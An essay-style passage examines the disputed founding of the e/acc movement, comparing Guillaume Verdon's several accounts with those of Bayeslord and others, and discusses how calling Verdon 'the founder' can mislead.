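Bayeslord kept the title of founder after Forbes named Verdon. The notes to Upstream's *E45* (2024), published on 9 February 2024, introduce "e/acc founder Bayeslord", who discussed the movement with the writer Nadia Asparouhova and the show's host, Erik Torenberg. Two months earlier, Upstream's *E36* (2023) described Bayeslord as Beff Jezos's "e/acc cofounder". No new information about 2022 seems to have come out in between, but the December episode was about Beff Jezos, and he wasn't a guest in February.

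The word "founder" without "co-" doesn't show that a person founded e/acc alone, because Bayeslord has also been called "founder" and nobody believes Bayeslord was the only one.

The February episode's chapter list shows about half an hour on e/acc's philosophy, two minutes on its leadership and a final chapter on a future "phase two". It lists no chapter on the movement's origin, so Bayeslord's most detailed account of how e/acc began still seems to be the one from March 2023.

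Asparouhova also wrote *Tech Strikes Back*, the New Atlantis essay that refers to "E/acc's founders" and calls Bayeslord "another pseudonymous founder". Her wording allows for more than two. She describes a live Twitter conversation in March 2023 in which the musician Grimes warned the founders that they were "freaking people out" and might bring on the regulation they feared. Asparouhova knew at least one founder, so her use of the plural is better evidence than most. But she doesn't list the founders or say who did what.

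Programme notes are much weaker evidence. Two sets disagree about who wrote "The Ethos of the Divine Age", a short article in Pirate Wires. The Upstream notes call it "Bayeslord's and Nadia's article", but the notes to Moment of Zen's *What does E/acc stand for?*, which Torenberg also recorded, call it Bayeslord's. One set must be wrong or incomplete, even though both possible authors were guests on both episodes. It would be unwise to rely on notes like these for who started a movement two years earlier.

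### Verdon's account of February 2024

Verdon had given his own account five days before Bayeslord's episode, in a nearly three-hour conversation on Twitter. According to a machine transcript, AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he traced the movement to his isolation at Google X. He said his work there was so secret that he hardly socialised even with colleagues, so he joined live audio conversations to find like-minded people. He compared the 3 a.m. talks to hunters meeting around a campfire at the end of the day, and thought they took place in 2021, when the pandemic had made everyone gloomy. That is earlier than the month or two of talks Bayeslord remembered, although they may have been describing different stages.

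Verdon mostly said "we" in this part of the story. He then described his life's mission, which he said he had followed since he was seven or eight. Its three stages were to understand physics, identify the technologies that would do most for civilisation, and build them. Changing the culture was an "extra mission", which he took on by "kick starting" e/acc. He added that he and Bayeslord had since pushed the memes hard, and that a large community had grown up around them. He therefore shared the credit for recruitment, even though that is the part of founding to which he has the strongest claim.

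Verdon seems to have said that the first blog post appeared on his own original Substack, which he could no longer access. Taken literally, this would make him the publisher of e/acc's first text. But he signed the July notes, which credited the May essay to Zestular, and a statement from 2022 is better evidence than a garbled transcript of something he said twenty months later.

Several innocent explanations are possible. Verdon may have reposted the essay on a newsletter of his own, or the software may have transcribed him incorrectly. He may also have confused that loss with the loss of his first Beff Jezos account on Twitter, which he described a few minutes later. He had registered the account with a disposable email address to protect his identity. When Twitter locked it over posts that said COVID had come from a laboratory, he couldn't log in to delete them, and support staff couldn't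 help.

### The Manifold interview of 2026

In July 2026, Steve Hsu released an interview with Verdon that he had recorded with two film-makers, John Greer and Lei Huang, for the documentary *Machine God*. The programme notes, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, describe Verdon as "best known as the founder" of e/acc. That is a fair description of his reputation, but Verdon mentions the others in the interview.

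Greer had asked about the history of the pseudonym and what being unmasked had changed, so Verdon began with himself. He said he had felt watched at Google X, and that limits on what he could say had begun to limit his thinking. He chose the name Beff Jezos so that people would connect him with Amazon instead of Google. He also wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his job, even though it was prestigious and might have helped him. He did not get to what being unmasked had changed.

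According to Manifold's transcript, Verdon then said he had met Bayeslord and "some other folks from the original e/acc blog post" in Twitter Spaces. After one long conversation, they wrote down some notes, which became the first post. He and Bayeslord later wrote "a proper manifesto". He was about to found Extropic, expected to work for at least ten years without a break, and used his last two weeks of holiday to try philosophy.

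His four main accounts of the origin compare as follows.

| Account | Whom he credited | What he claimed for himself |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, diyhpl.us | Bayeslord and "a few other guys"; Zestular for the name | Having worked on "some nugget" of the idea all his life |
| December 2023, Fridman interview | Bayeslord, as co-founder and co-author of the manifesto | Feeling a duty to "engineer a movement" of optimism |
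| February 2024, AlphaGrowth | An unnamed "we" for the first notes; Bayeslord for spreading the memes | "Kick starting" e/acc; apparently, having the first post on his Substack |
| July 2026, Manifold | Unnamed others for the first post; Bayeslord for the manifesto | Creating the Beff Jezos character and using it to shift the debate |

Verdon mentions Bayeslord in all four accounts. He hasn't steadily claimed more credit for himself, since in 2026 he again described the first post as a group effort. He credited Zestular with the movement's name in March 2023 but left out the name's origin in the three later accounts, so people who know only those won't learn that someone else chose it. His memory of a group effort is consistent with Zestular having written the May essay, because the essay grew out of the group's talks.

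The largest addition in 2026 is a theory of what Verdon was doing. He said that Twitter's algorithm used to reward any strong reaction, whether people agreed or disagreed, and that opinion on every subject therefore settled at two extremes. He compared this to a Markov chain. In such a process, the chances of each next step depend only on the present state, and the process can settle into a stable pattern. Many Markov chains don't settle at two extremes, and he gave no figures to show that this one would.

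From this he concluded that a moderate case for AI would get nowhere, and that he needed to take the position opposite the safety camp, whatever his own views. He used Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" to do this. He said he could write a hundred short posts in a day and reach far more people than with one careful argument. He told Greer, "And we won, right? At least for now."

This is a plausible account of how e/acc won followers, and it may explain why the movement came to sound so much more confident than Zestular's worried essay. It is less convincing as an account of how e/acc began. Verdon had earlier described his first announcement as partly a joke. He also told Hsu that AI safety was "the only ideology" in the Bay Area when he arrived "three and some change years ago", and that he thought it needed a counterweight. That would put his arrival around the beginning of 2023,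 when e/acc was already more than six months old. He presumably meant his return, since he had lived in Mountain View during his time at Google X. Either way, the remark is about what he wanted the movement to do once it existed.

### When "founder" misleads

After all these interviews, Verdon's own profile still read "founder @ e/acc", not "co-founder", in October 2026. Lonsdale introduced him as "one of its pioneers", then wrote two sentences later that he "started e/acc" to counter the doomers.

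Other descriptions give Verdon's role without calling him a founder or co-founder of the movement. In December 2024, Reason described Beff Jezos as an account devoted to spreading the e/acc message. A speaker biography from TEDAI, an AI conference, says he is "spearheading" the movement and uses "founded" only for Extropic. Briefly's *Extropic Aims to Disrupt the Data Center Bonanza*, an excerpt from a Wired article about his chips, connects him with the Beff Jezos persona and e/acc, but the passage doesn't say who founded e/acc.

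Encyclopedia entries in late 2026 are more explicit. They rightly call him a co-founder or one of the founders, and they describe e/acc's precise origins as unclear. "Unclear" is too cautious for the name and the first texts, since a screenshot and two dated essays survive, but it is fair for the conversations that came before them. Nobody seems to have published a scholarly history of those conversations, and any such history would probably have to depend on the same few memories.

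Verdon can honestly call himself either a founder or a co-founder of e/acc, because every co-founder is a founder. Calling him "the founder" is different, because it implies that there were no others. The job title "founder @ e/acc" has no article, so it is true as it stands, though "co-founder" would make clear that he wasn't the only one.

"He started e/acc" is harder to judge because it doesn't strictly rule out anyone else. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners expect speakers to give as much relevant information as the conversation needs. If someone mentions only one person when explaining how a movement began, listeners reasonably conclude that this person acted alone, or at least that the others didn't matter. A speaker can therefore mislead them without saying anything false.

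In an example from Verdon's other work, the heading of his TEDAI biography calls him "Creator of TensorFlow Quantum", while the text underneath says that he "co-created" it. Someone who copies only the heading into a conference programme will wrongly suggest that he created it alone. Much the same happens when people quote the Manifold notes without listening to the interview.

How misleading "founder" is depends mostly on its purpose. In a caption or an introduction, it is there to show why Verdon is worth hearing, and hardly anyone will draw conclusions from it about May 2022. In an account of the movement's origin, it identifies who began e/acc, so the singular is wrong unless the others are mentioned nearby. Lonsdale's sentence is an account of the origin, because it also gives Verdon's reason as the reason e/acc began.

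The question matters beyond credit because readers who think Verdon founded the movement alone will mistake his opinions for its founding doctrine, including the post-humanism that the July notes attribute to him by name. They will also miss the worries in Zestular's essay.

### Who speaks for the movement now

Verdon is still the person people invite when they want to hear from e/acc. Manifold recorded him at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley. He called the venue the heart of the rationalist community, whose members have worried about AI much longer than most people. Greer told him that he was very influential and that one person there had objected to giving him a platform. Greer's remarks are better evidence of how seriously Verdon's opponents take him than of his authority among e/accs. Verdon described messages from former doomers who had stopped being depressed and started companies.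 He said he could change people's minds in person, but that this was "not very scalable".

Verdon's position has softened since 2022, though others who use the label don't have to follow him. He told Greer that he used to want pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is necessary. He argued that very little information about what happens in an economy can reach the people at the top, so they should send only a few simple decisions back down. His example was the Federal Reserve, which he described as making one choice for the whole country. He allowed that AI might eventually need some regulation, but thought none was best for now.

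Others have spoken for e/acc too, but the clearest examples are from 2023 and 2024, when Bayeslord appeared on podcasts and published in Pirate Wires. Zestular doesn't seem to have returned to describe how e/acc began. The account creatine_cycle, which announced the "new philosophy" in May 2022, now belongs to a podcast host who goes by Jayden. Jayden interviewed Verdon for Members of Technical Staff's *Emergency Pod Extropic Hardware Launch, with Gill Verdon* on the day Extropic launched its new computing hardware. The episode notes describe Verdon as "Extropic founder and CEO".

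Verdon's attention seems to have moved the same way. When Huang asked him near the end of the Manifold recording what he was most proud of, Verdon named his early quantum algorithms for AI and Extropic's attempt to get 10,000 times more intelligence from each watt. He didn't mention founding e/acc.
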